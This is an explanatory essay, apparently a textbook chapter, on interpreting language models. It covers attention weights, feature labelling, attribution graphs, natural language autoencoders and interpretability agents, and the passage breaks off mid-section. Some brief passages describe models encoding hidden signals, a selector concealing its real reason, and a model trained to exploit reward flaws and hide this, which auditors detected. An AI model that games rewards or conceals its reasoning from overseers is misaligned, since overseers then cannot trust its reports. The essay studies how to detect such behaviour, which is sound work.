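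The other option is to report results for several reasonable settings, as Zhang and Nanda advise for the choice of which words to corrupt. If the ward shifts the predicted risk by 6 to 8 points under every reasonable baseline, the hospital can retrain the model without arguing about which baseline is best. If the shift ranges from 0.5 to 8 points, the hospital's decision depends on the baseline, and someone must defend one. Readers can pick whichever result they like, so reporting several works best when the designer fixes the list of settings beforehand and prints each result next to its comparison. Averaging the results doesn't avoid the need to choose a comparison. For the customer's bill, the average would be 3.25 for the number of items and 2.75 for the price, which is right only for someone who wants to compare her with an equal mix of people who bought nothing and people who got a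 free sample.

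## Giving the evidence a meaning

Once a designer has fixed the question and the settings, the extractor returns numbers, and somebody has to work out what they mean. Suppose that, for a hospital's risk model, the extractor assigns a large contribution to the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test. Nobody on the team expected this, since the hour of a test can't make anyone ill. One member guesses that doctors order tests at three in the morning only for patients who worry them. If that is true, the team should have expected the large contribution.

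### Reasoning from evidence to hypothesis

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation from philosophy and psychology, takes the standard form of abduction from Charles Peirce. In this form, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be expected, so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

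For Peirce, abduction gives us reason only to suspect that a hypothesis is true, and he distinguished it from accepting a hypothesis after experiments. Miller also describes a stronger version, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation. In this version, we conclude that a hypothesis is probably true when no other hypothesis explains the evidence as well.

The team's guess is one of three hypotheses that would explain the large contribution. Another is that tests at night come mostly from the emergency department, where patients are sicker. The third is that the database enters midnight whenever the hour is missing, and staff are most likely to leave the hour out when a patient dies before they finish the record. If the third is true, the model relies on a recording error that reveals the outcome, and the hospital shouldn't use the model.

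Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how far the evidence can help. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a large contribution would be 90% likely whether the cause was worried doctors or the recording error. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so a designer who thought worried doctors four times as likely as the error will still think so after seeing the evidence, based entirely on their earlier judgement. To choose between the two hypotheses using evidence, the team needs a prediction on which they differ. If the recording error is to blame, the contribution should come from tests stamped exactly midnight, whereas worried doctors would also raise it for tests stamped ten past three.

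Another weakness of inference to the best explanation is that it compares only the hypotheses somebody has thought of. A designer who doesn't know how the database handles missing hours will never consider the recording error. Miller reports that people pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and that cognitive biases influence the choice. It therefore matters which hypotheses come to mind first.

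### Human reasons for machine behaviour

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around. Participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Psychologists call this social attribution. Miller stresses that the term covers how people perceive the causes of behaviour, whatever the real causes are.

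The habit is useful because it produces hypotheses quickly. A driver who thinks that the navigation system "wants" to avoid the motorway can predict its next suggestion without knowing its code. But the habit limits which hypotheses the designer considers. In the psychologist Bertram Malle's model, which Miller describes, people look for reasons when behaviour seems intentional and for plain causes when it doesn't. A designer who sees a model's output as intentional will therefore look for what the model believed and wanted, and may never consider missing values in a database.

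People tend to explain others' behaviour by their character when the situation would explain it better. A designer who does the same with a model will blame a run of wrong answers on the model's "overconfidence" when the wording of the prompts caused them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, apply these ideas to language models. They mention systems that consistently translate "doctor" with masculine forms. A user may conclude that the model believes all doctors are male, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. A more mundane hypothesis is that masculine forms were more common in the translations it learned from. Either would make the output unsurprising, but a belief should also affect other tasks, such as answering questions about a female doctor, while a pattern learned from translations might not affect them.

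Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a designer has to get both causal attribution and social attribution right. Causal attribution is the account of which step in the model led to which, and social attribution is the purpose people read into those steps. An explanation can describe the steps accurately and still mislead because people assume the wrong purpose.

Their main example is a kind of model built to explain itself. One part, the selector, picks words from a text, and another, the predictor, receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. But a reader will assume that the predictor used the words' meaning, which the design does not ensure. The selector could pick words near the start of a text for one answer and words near the end for the other, and the predictor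 could then get the answer from their position.

To test whether such a code was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier that saw which positions the selector had picked, but not the words. For one published system, it predicted the answer for film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. For news articles with four possible topics, it reached 41%, compared with 25% from guessing. They say this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. The pattern could also arise without a code, since reviewers may put praise and criticism in different places. But the result shows that the positions contain information that a reader wouldn't think to look for.

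Another of their examples is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews and that human annotators don't highlight such words. It might classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlighted word would look like a sensible reason and hide the actual one. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the model has an incentive to "lie and pretend" it made an innocent mistake, even though their paper is about the dangers of social attribution. Training would produce this selector if it scored well, without anything in the model that amounts to pretending.

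They propose reversing the order. The model first predicts from the full text, then the selector picks some words, and the designer checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This rules out secret codes, because the selector no longer influences the prediction. But like sufficiency, the check shows only that the highlighted words are enough for the answer. "Disappointed" might pass even if the prediction for the full review had depended on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the words support the answer.

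### Attention weights

The name "attention" encourages social attribution too, because people attend to what matters to them. Inside a language model, attention is a weighted average. The model holds a vector hᵢ for each word, and an attention component combines them into

c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

where the weights αᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The intuitive interpretation is that a word with a large weight was important for the output. A designer can read the weights straight off the model and colour in the words, which made this one of the most popular explanations of language models.

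Different weights can produce the same output. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, and "brilliant", "moving" and "by" have the values 2, 2 and −1. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If "brilliant" and "moving" swap weights, the picture shown to the reader would highlight "moving" instead of "brilliant", but the average, and so the model's output, would stay the same. A word with a large weight can also contribute very little to the average. A word with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.07, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5.

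Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for such problems in real models. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but neither agreed strongly with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) describe these experiments in *Attention is not not Explanation* before replying to them.

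Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights in trained models. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and found them for many texts. They argued that if completely different weights would have given the same answer, the original weights can't be a faithful account of why the model gave it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the search. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the model that computes them. An average film review has 179 words or word pieces, so they could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and their success is hardly surprising. Nobody had shown that a complete model would ever produce such weights.

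Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran several tests, all on an older kind of network called an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. First they gave every word the same weight and trained the model again. On two sets of news articles, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped these datasets from the argument, since attention can't explain much about a model that works almost as well without it. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights mattered there.

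They also trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. This worked for film reviews, where one such model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.693. These alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, which could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, but they confirmed that the same predictions are compatible with quite different weights.

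In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether all these weights are equally good by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. For film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to be different. The pattern was similar for two of the other three datasets, but for the third, anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones.

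This shows that the original weights usually mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model's answer depended on them, which a faithful explanation would have to establish. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the weights capture a kind of importance that isn't specific to one model. They also argue more broadly that attention provides "an" explanation and nobody should have taken it for "the" explanation. That is fair if the designer wants a plausible explanation, but they agree that anyone hoping for the one true account of a prediction should hesitate.

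Later researchers mostly stopped treating attention weights alone as an explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision flipped. The attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicted this better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other fixes, such as accounting for the size of the vectors, and cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs attention to explain a model when other measures of importance already exist. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care when drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

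Designers still use attention weights, but the better designers test what they infer from them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) is about a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper treats the model's attention to sentences as a partial explanation, and checks this by deleting the sentences with the highest weights and seeing how the prediction changes.

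*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why an explanation of a model's failures should also be checked against its successes. Its experiments told a language model not to use a particular word, which the model sometimes used anyway. In the failures where the word was otherwise very likely, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention and the words "Do not" received 0.006, so the model attended more to the word than to the ban. It did the same when it obeyed, with figures of 0.012 and 0.006. In terms of Bayes' rule, an attention pattern that is equally likely in successes and failures can't explain the difference between them. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow from but not what the model does with it.

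### Labelling a feature

Attention weights at least belong to words. The features inside a model have only numbers, so a designer who wants to mention one in an explanation must first give it a name. Many of these features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write its two steps as

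z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)  and  x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the activation, z is a long list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding activations from few features. The autoencoder would meet this goal just as well if no human could understand any of the features.

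The usual way to name a feature is to run a large collection of texts through the model, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ten or twenty. The designer then labels the feature with something those texts have in common. Increasingly, another language model does the reading and labelling. This is abduction again, because the label is chosen for how well it would explain the list. For example, if the top texts all contain song titles, perhaps the feature detects song titles.

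*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily people can give evidence the wrong meaning. The paper examined single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In that layer, the activation for each sentence is a list of 768 numbers. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The natural label was something like "song titles".

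With sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top sentences for the same neuron described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. With a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. The model was the same in each case, but two designers who each worked from a different collection would have confidently given the neuron different labels.

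Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated this for more neurons, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the collections.

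The comparison with random directions weakens such interpretations most, because nobody would claim that the model had learned an arbitrary mixture as a concept. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron stands for anything in particular.

Geometry explains much of this. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of the sentence's position in a 768-dimensional space. In two dimensions, a question about a song might be at (3, 5) and a sentence about a dated event at (3, −5). They are far apart but have the same first coordinate. If the Quora questions fill the upper part of the space and the Wikipedia sentences fill the lower part, song questions will top the first neuron's list for Quora and dated events will top its list for Wikipedia.

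Each list also looks consistent because BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences at the edge of a collection tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed that the collections occupy largely separate regions. They also blame the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more readily than others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a common word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, as a neuron's activation rose. In any single collection, this held for between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words. About 1.6% of the pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. So some directions keep their meaning across different kinds of text, but most that look consistent in one collection don't. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

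A label based on the top examples from one collection has the same weakness however the feature was found. This applies to models newer than BERT and to sparse autoencoders, which were designed partly because single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. Reading only the strongest examples causes another problem, even with a single collection.

Suppose a designer reads the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly, finds that 19 come from contracts, and labels the feature "contracts". The designer then draws 100 passages at random from all those that activate the feature, strongly or weakly, and finds that 40 come from contracts. The designer also runs the model on a large set of contract passages, and the feature is active on 10% of them.

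| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of the 20 strongest | When the feature is extremely active, the text is nearly always a contract | When the feature is active at all, the text is probably a contract |
| 40 of 100 from all levels | About 40% of the passages that activate the feature are contracts | The feature responds only to contracts |
| 10% of contract text | Some contract passages activate the feature | If the feature is inactive, the text isn't a contract |

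The label has some value. If 20,000 passages in a collection of a million come from contracts, the feature is active on 2,000 of them. Those 2,000 make up 40% of the passages that activate it, so it is also active on 3,000 of the other 980,000, or about 0.3%. A contract passage is therefore about 33 times as likely as any other passage to activate the feature. But someone who used the feature to detect contract passages would miss 18,000 of them, and 60% of the passages flagged would not come from contracts.

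The designer may find a better label by reading the 60 passages that didn't fit. Perhaps they come from library rules and parking notices, and require somebody to do something by a certain date, as do the contract passages that activate the feature. "Duties with a deadline" would explain all three results, including why the feature stays inactive on the many contract passages without deadlines. But the designer chose this label to fit these passages, so the fit proves little until the label also predicts which new passages activate the feature.

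All these numbers describe when the feature is active, but not what it does. Liu and Deng think this is the main fault of labels based on top examples. A feature that is active on contracts might help the model write legal language or lead it to answer formally, or it might have almost no effect. Liu and Deng propose reading a feature's role from the model's weights instead. Multiplying the feature's row in W₂ by the weights that produce the logits shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 promotes "freezer", "frozen", "chilled" and related words. Another promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and other fragments that are spelled similarly but share no topic.

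About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed Liu and Deng's criteria for promoting a coherent group of tokens. That share depends heavily on their cutoffs, which they set at the median of one chosen layer. Still, the result is a useful warning that a feature need not stand for anything a person could name. Some features may instead influence where the next layer directs its attention, and researchers who write a label for every feature don't allow for that possibility.

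### Attribution graphs

An explanation of how a model reached its answer usually needs many features and the connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for mapping these connections. They first build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for some of the original model's components. The transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, imitates those components using features that a person may be able to interpret. They then trace how the features affect one another on a single prompt.

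The result is an attribution graph. *circuit-tracer*, a public software library for the method, computes the direct effect of each input token and active feature on every other feature and on the output logits. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent what the replacement model failed to reproduce.

Šekrst and Geld discuss the best-known example, in which researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and an intervention on that feature later supported this account. Šekrst and Geld call the graph alone a hypothesis, partly because it describes the replacement model, which may reach the same outputs as the original model in a different way. They compare studying the replacement model to the way biologists study one organism to learn about another.

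A short chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is easy to understand, but the raw graph is far more complicated. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) observes that most graphs have too many nodes for anyone to interpret by hand. Somebody must first prune the graph by removing the nodes that matter least. Suppose ten features each account for 5% of the influence on the answer and 500 others account for 0.1% each. A designer who keeps the strongest features until they cover half the influence gets a graph with ten features, while one who wants to cover 70% must keep 210. The smaller graph is easier to explain, but it leaves out half of the influence on the answer.

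The designer then has to name the remaining features, with all the difficulties of labelling, and sort them into groups called supernodes. Features for Texan cities, Texan politics and the word "Texas" might all go into a supernode called "Texas". This grouping turns dozens of nodes into a story with three steps. The grouping depends on the prompt, so for a question about Texan elections, the designer would probably keep the politics features separate.

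All this takes time, and Šekrst and Geld write that each prompt required a great deal of human effort on top of the cost of training the transcoder. When Anthropic released tools for the method, it included graphs that its researchers hadn't yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, have since reproduced and extended the work.

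According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the method, only about 25% of prompts led to a satisfying insight. The graphs are especially hard to read where a feature's role is to prevent an output. They also don't explain why the model attended to one position rather than another, which is part of what people had hoped to learn from attention weights. If the published examples come mainly from the prompts that worked, they will make models look easier to explain than they are.

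Several research teams have tried to make the grouping of features depend less on one person's judgement. *ADAG* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had grouped features by hand, so nobody had said what makes a good supernode. It proposes that features in a group should respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output. The second condition matters because features that respond to the same thing often have opposite effects. If one feature for Texas raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 and another lowers it by 1.5, a supernode containing both has a net effect of 0.5, and the designer may dismiss it as unimportant.

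To prevent this, *ADAG* scores the similarity of two features with a harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the similarity of their inputs, b is the similarity of their effects, and any negative value counts as zero. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.2. An ordinary average would be 0.35, which might be enough to group the features, but the harmonic mean is zero.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tests the features on extra prompts and groups them by fixed rules. A researcher can trace each feature's assignment to the threshold that caused it, and change that threshold if it seems wrong. The method still depends on human judgement, because someone had to choose the prompts and thresholds, but it makes that judgement visible.

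*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the features. The model proposes named groups from descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the other features in batches of 50, then merges or drops groups and moves features that seem misplaced. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better on two automated measures. The method can therefore save a lot of work, but nobody knows how good the human groups were, so matching them is a modest achievement.

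The three methods also differ in which features they group together. *ADAG* groups features by their connections to the input and output, while the language model groups them by their descriptions, which may reveal little about what the features do. The language model is also instructed to avoid groups for punctuation and very common words, because these are less informative. This rule is reasonable for making a graph readable, but it assumes that models don't use what people find uninformative. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted texts of their film reviews. Those counts alone predicted one system's answers 58% of the time, compared with 51% for the same counts from the full texts. If a model did rely on features for commas, a designer who followed the rule would leave them out of the explanation.

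## Using a language model to write the interpretation

Designers use language models to name features mainly because there are too many features for people to read. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features each on single layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. At five minutes per label, a person would need about 5,460 hours to label one of these autoencoders, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Šekrst and Geld put the number of features inside a commercial model in the millions.

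A language model can write all those labels quickly and cheaply, but someone must then check whether they are any good. If that meant reading all the passages again, using the model would save no time.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the labelling of single neurons in GPT-2 and the checking of those labels. One language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a label. Another model uses the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The label's score is how well these predictions match the real activations.

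Jin and colleagues used a simpler version in which the second model only predicts whether a feature is active. In one of their examples, the first model receives 15 passages with the activating words marked, such as "round" before "bowl" and "circular" before "cross section". It is instructed to write a label of at most 30 words that is neither too specific nor too broad, and it writes that the feature responds to words describing round or circular shapes. The second model then receives this label and 15 new passages, and lists the ones where it predicts the feature is active.

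Six of the new passages contain "round" or "circular". Five are about shapes, including a crater and some flying discs, and the sixth is about the eleventh round of a sports series. Suppose the feature responds to the words whatever they mean, so it is active in all six. A second model that follows the label will leave out the sports series and get 14 of 15 right, or 93%. The correct label, "the words 'round' and 'circular'", would score 100%. Only the sports passage separates the two labels, because the five about shapes fit both, and the other nine, on subjects such as Facebook and stock traders, are easy to rule out under either.

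A label can score highly for predicting a feature's activity even if it describes something merely correlated with what activates the feature. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that such a label may fail when the data change. In an invented example, a feature responds to sums of money in dollars, but its label is "financial news". Of 1,000 test passages, 100 contain a dollar sum, and 95 of those are financial news. Another 10 are financial news without a dollar sum. The label is wrong for 5 + 10 = 15 passages and scores 98.5%. On 1,000 advertisements for used furniture, 900 of which state a price in dollars, the same label predicts no activity and scores 10%.

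A label can also score highly while leaving out what a feature does, which was Liu and Deng's complaint about such labels. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features connected with personality traits. They used pairs of sentences describing opposite reactions to the same situation, such as working carefully to meet a deadline or putting the work off. One feature was active in 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the others. Using a label such as "conscientious behaviour" to predict whether the feature was active would have given the right answer for about 89% of the sentences.

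But when they steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, its answers hardly changed. The model wrote that it would "remain calm and focused" whether they strengthened the feature or reversed it. Steering with a feature for extraversion changed the answers from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm". A designer who relied on the prediction score alone would have reported that both features control personality.

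### Comparing the model with people

Zhang and colleagues had 723 candidate features and needed to find the ones that changed the model's answers. For each feature, a judge had to read the answers at several steering strengths and decide whether they were coherent and showed a clear change in the trait. The researchers gave this task to a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and to three psychologists, who judged separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

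| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The paper reports that the language model found 103 of the psychologists' 138 features, or 75%, and calls such models effective auxiliary tools that still need human oversight. But the model picked 286 features in total, so only 36% of its picks matched the psychologists' choices. A designer who relied on the model's picks would have used mostly features that the experts rejected.

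Overall, the two sides agreed on 505 of the 723 features, or 70%. This sounds respectable until we notice that a judge who rejected every feature without reading anything would have agreed with the psychologists on 585, or 81%. A measure called kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Given how many features each side kept, we would expect them to agree on about 56% by luck, so kappa is (70 − 56) / (100 − 56), or about 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Before their discussion, the psychologists had an average kappa of 0.74 with one another. (That figure comes from a version of the formula for three people, so the comparison is only rough.)

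Jin and colleagues got a much more favourable result. Three annotators followed the same two steps as the language models for 30 features. They first read the marked passages and wrote their own label, then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of these matched GPT-5-mini's.

Part of the difference comes from how the figures were calculated. The 97.3% includes all the passages that both sides easily ruled out, whereas the 75% and the 36% count only the features that somebody kept. But overall agreement in the psychologists' task was only 70%, so the tasks must account for much of the gap. It is usually obvious whether a passage mentions something round, but the difference in how extraverted two paragraphs sound is a matter of degree, so the judge must also decide how much change is enough. The language model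 may have had a lower threshold than the psychologists, although it was instructed to reject a feature whenever it was unsure.

The easier task also made some disagreement between people and the model harder to see. Jin and colleagues found that each annotator disagreed with the model on about 12 of 450 predictions, yet the features' scores from people and from the model had an average correlation of only 0.74. If most features score 14 or 15 out of 15, a dozen disagreements are enough to change how the features rank. GPT-5-mini is therefore more reliable for estimating an autoencoder's average score than for choosing between two labels.

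Neither comparison established that the labels were true. Given passages about dollar sums in financial news, an annotator and a language model could both write the label "financial news" and then agree on every prediction, even if that label were wrong.

### Turning a whole activation into text

Each label describes one feature, but many features are active at once, so a designer who wants to know what a model is doing at some point in a text has to piece their labels together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to describe the whole activation in English. Šekrst and Geld describe this method in detail.

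A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to explain what an activation h means, with h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short fragments of text. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.

The training objective is to minimize the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights a little at a time to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer can't be trained directly this way, because its output is a choice of words and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so it learns by reinforcement learning. Texts that lead to a better reconstruction receive a higher reward, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce similar texts.

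This goal doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two parts could learn a private code, much as a selector could pass the answer to a predictor through the positions of the chosen words. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. The summaries stand in for what the model might be "thinking" at that point. The developers concede that this is inelegant and may introduce a bias that the later training doesn't remove.

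They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all the activations in the test set. If the average squared distance is 10 between the activations and their mean, and 3 between the activations and their reconstructions, then the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. For three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), the FVE was between about 0.6 and 0.8. That is a lot to recover from a short English text, but it applies to only one layer, about two thirds of the way through each model. The text leaves out any information found only at other layers.

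In one of their tests, after the model had finished the first line of a couplet, the verbalizer's text described an intention to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than a reconstruction score, because the original model's behaviour could have contradicted the explanation.

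### Identifying an activation without describing it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check an explanation of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The developers therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. They give the example of a state explained as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the mention of "sorry" and "unfortunately" alone. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the reconstruction just as accurate. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score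 only if the new words moved ĥ, and would improve the score if they happened to move ĥ towards h, whether or not the claim was true.

The couplet doesn't refute this. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the reconstruction, and steering with the result changed what the model wrote, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this shows only that the word identifies a state that affects the output. In another test, the researchers edited a text to describe even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed. The developers took this as evidence that the text had revealed the model's belief. But as with the supposed belief about being tested, other kinds of state would have passed the same test, and the steering may simply have worked like an instruction in the prompt.

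The developers' own measurements also support the objection. When they removed single claims about the input from the verbalizer's texts, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, as we would hope. But removing false claims on a related subject also worsened it more than removing unrelated false ones. If a passage is about Paris, a false mention of Lyon helps the reconstructor more than a false mention of algebra, because Lyon is closer to the passage's subject. Both trends were noisy, and the proportion of invented claims stayed flat during training. If the reward strongly favoured truth, that proportion should have fallen.

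These measurements covered only claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Designers most want claims about what the model was planning or believed, but those are the hardest to check and were not measured. In their abstract, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the texts as "plausible interpretations of model internals" that become more informative during training, but a plausible and increasingly informative text can still be wrong about the model's reasons.

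The developers are more cautious about the method than its publicity suggests. Šekrst and Geld report that Anthropic's researchers read the texts for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and check what they find by other methods. By contrast, Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public tool for trying the method, introduces it as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English".

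This caution has been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, and the verbalizer's texts suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt explained this. The researchers searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses, which independently confirmed the hypothesis from the verbalizer. In another case, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The texts indicated that the model was using a stored answer, and attribution graphs supported this.

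Reading for themes protects against random errors, since a verbalizer is unlikely to produce the same false detail at ten successive words by chance, but a consistent bias, such as one learned from Claude's summaries, could produce the same false theme every time. Only the second check, by another method, can catch such a bias. Šekrst and Geld argue that this check is missing where people need it most. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they have no independent record of a production model's hidden goals.

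The method can still help find such goals despite this objection. In one exercise, researchers used a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. An automated auditor with access to a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data. However, the researchers could tell that the auditor had succeeded only because they already knew the answer. Its success is a reason to investigate a suggestion about a production model, but not to accept it.

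### Agents that run their own experiments

In all these methods, people decide which evidence the language model sees, but an interpretability agent chooses its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of circuits that other researchers had already found. For each part, the agent looked at initial results, wrote three to five hypotheses, chose the next experiments and repeated the process until it settled on a description. It could patch activations, inspect attention weights and write new prompts, and it used these tools an average of 14 times per part. A language model then grouped the parts by their descriptions.

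To evaluate the agent, Haklay and colleagues compared its conclusions with six published circuit analyses by people. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The agent looked competitive, though it did not consistently match the experts. A simpler system, which received one fixed set of results and wrote its description in a single step, also looked competitive, so the agent's freedom to experiment had apparently not helped. Haklay and colleagues then looked more closely and found that the comparison was a poor test of both systems.

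One problem was that a published answer could itself be uncertain. Earlier researchers had described a component of a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The old label may still be a fair summary of what the head does in the original task, but it is too uncertain for a different description to count as an error.

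The agent may also have memorised the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the circuit too. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. But the simpler system once described a head as a "name mover", a term the original researchers had invented.

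For some other tasks, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper but could guess much of the answer. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks which object is in a particular box. This task has a limited number of sensible solutions, and Claude's guess at the algorithm resembled the published one. A description that anyone could guess from the prompts is weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the model's activations.

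Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from evidence by corrupting the experimental results for the John and Mary circuit. They mixed each real result with a scrambled version of it:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

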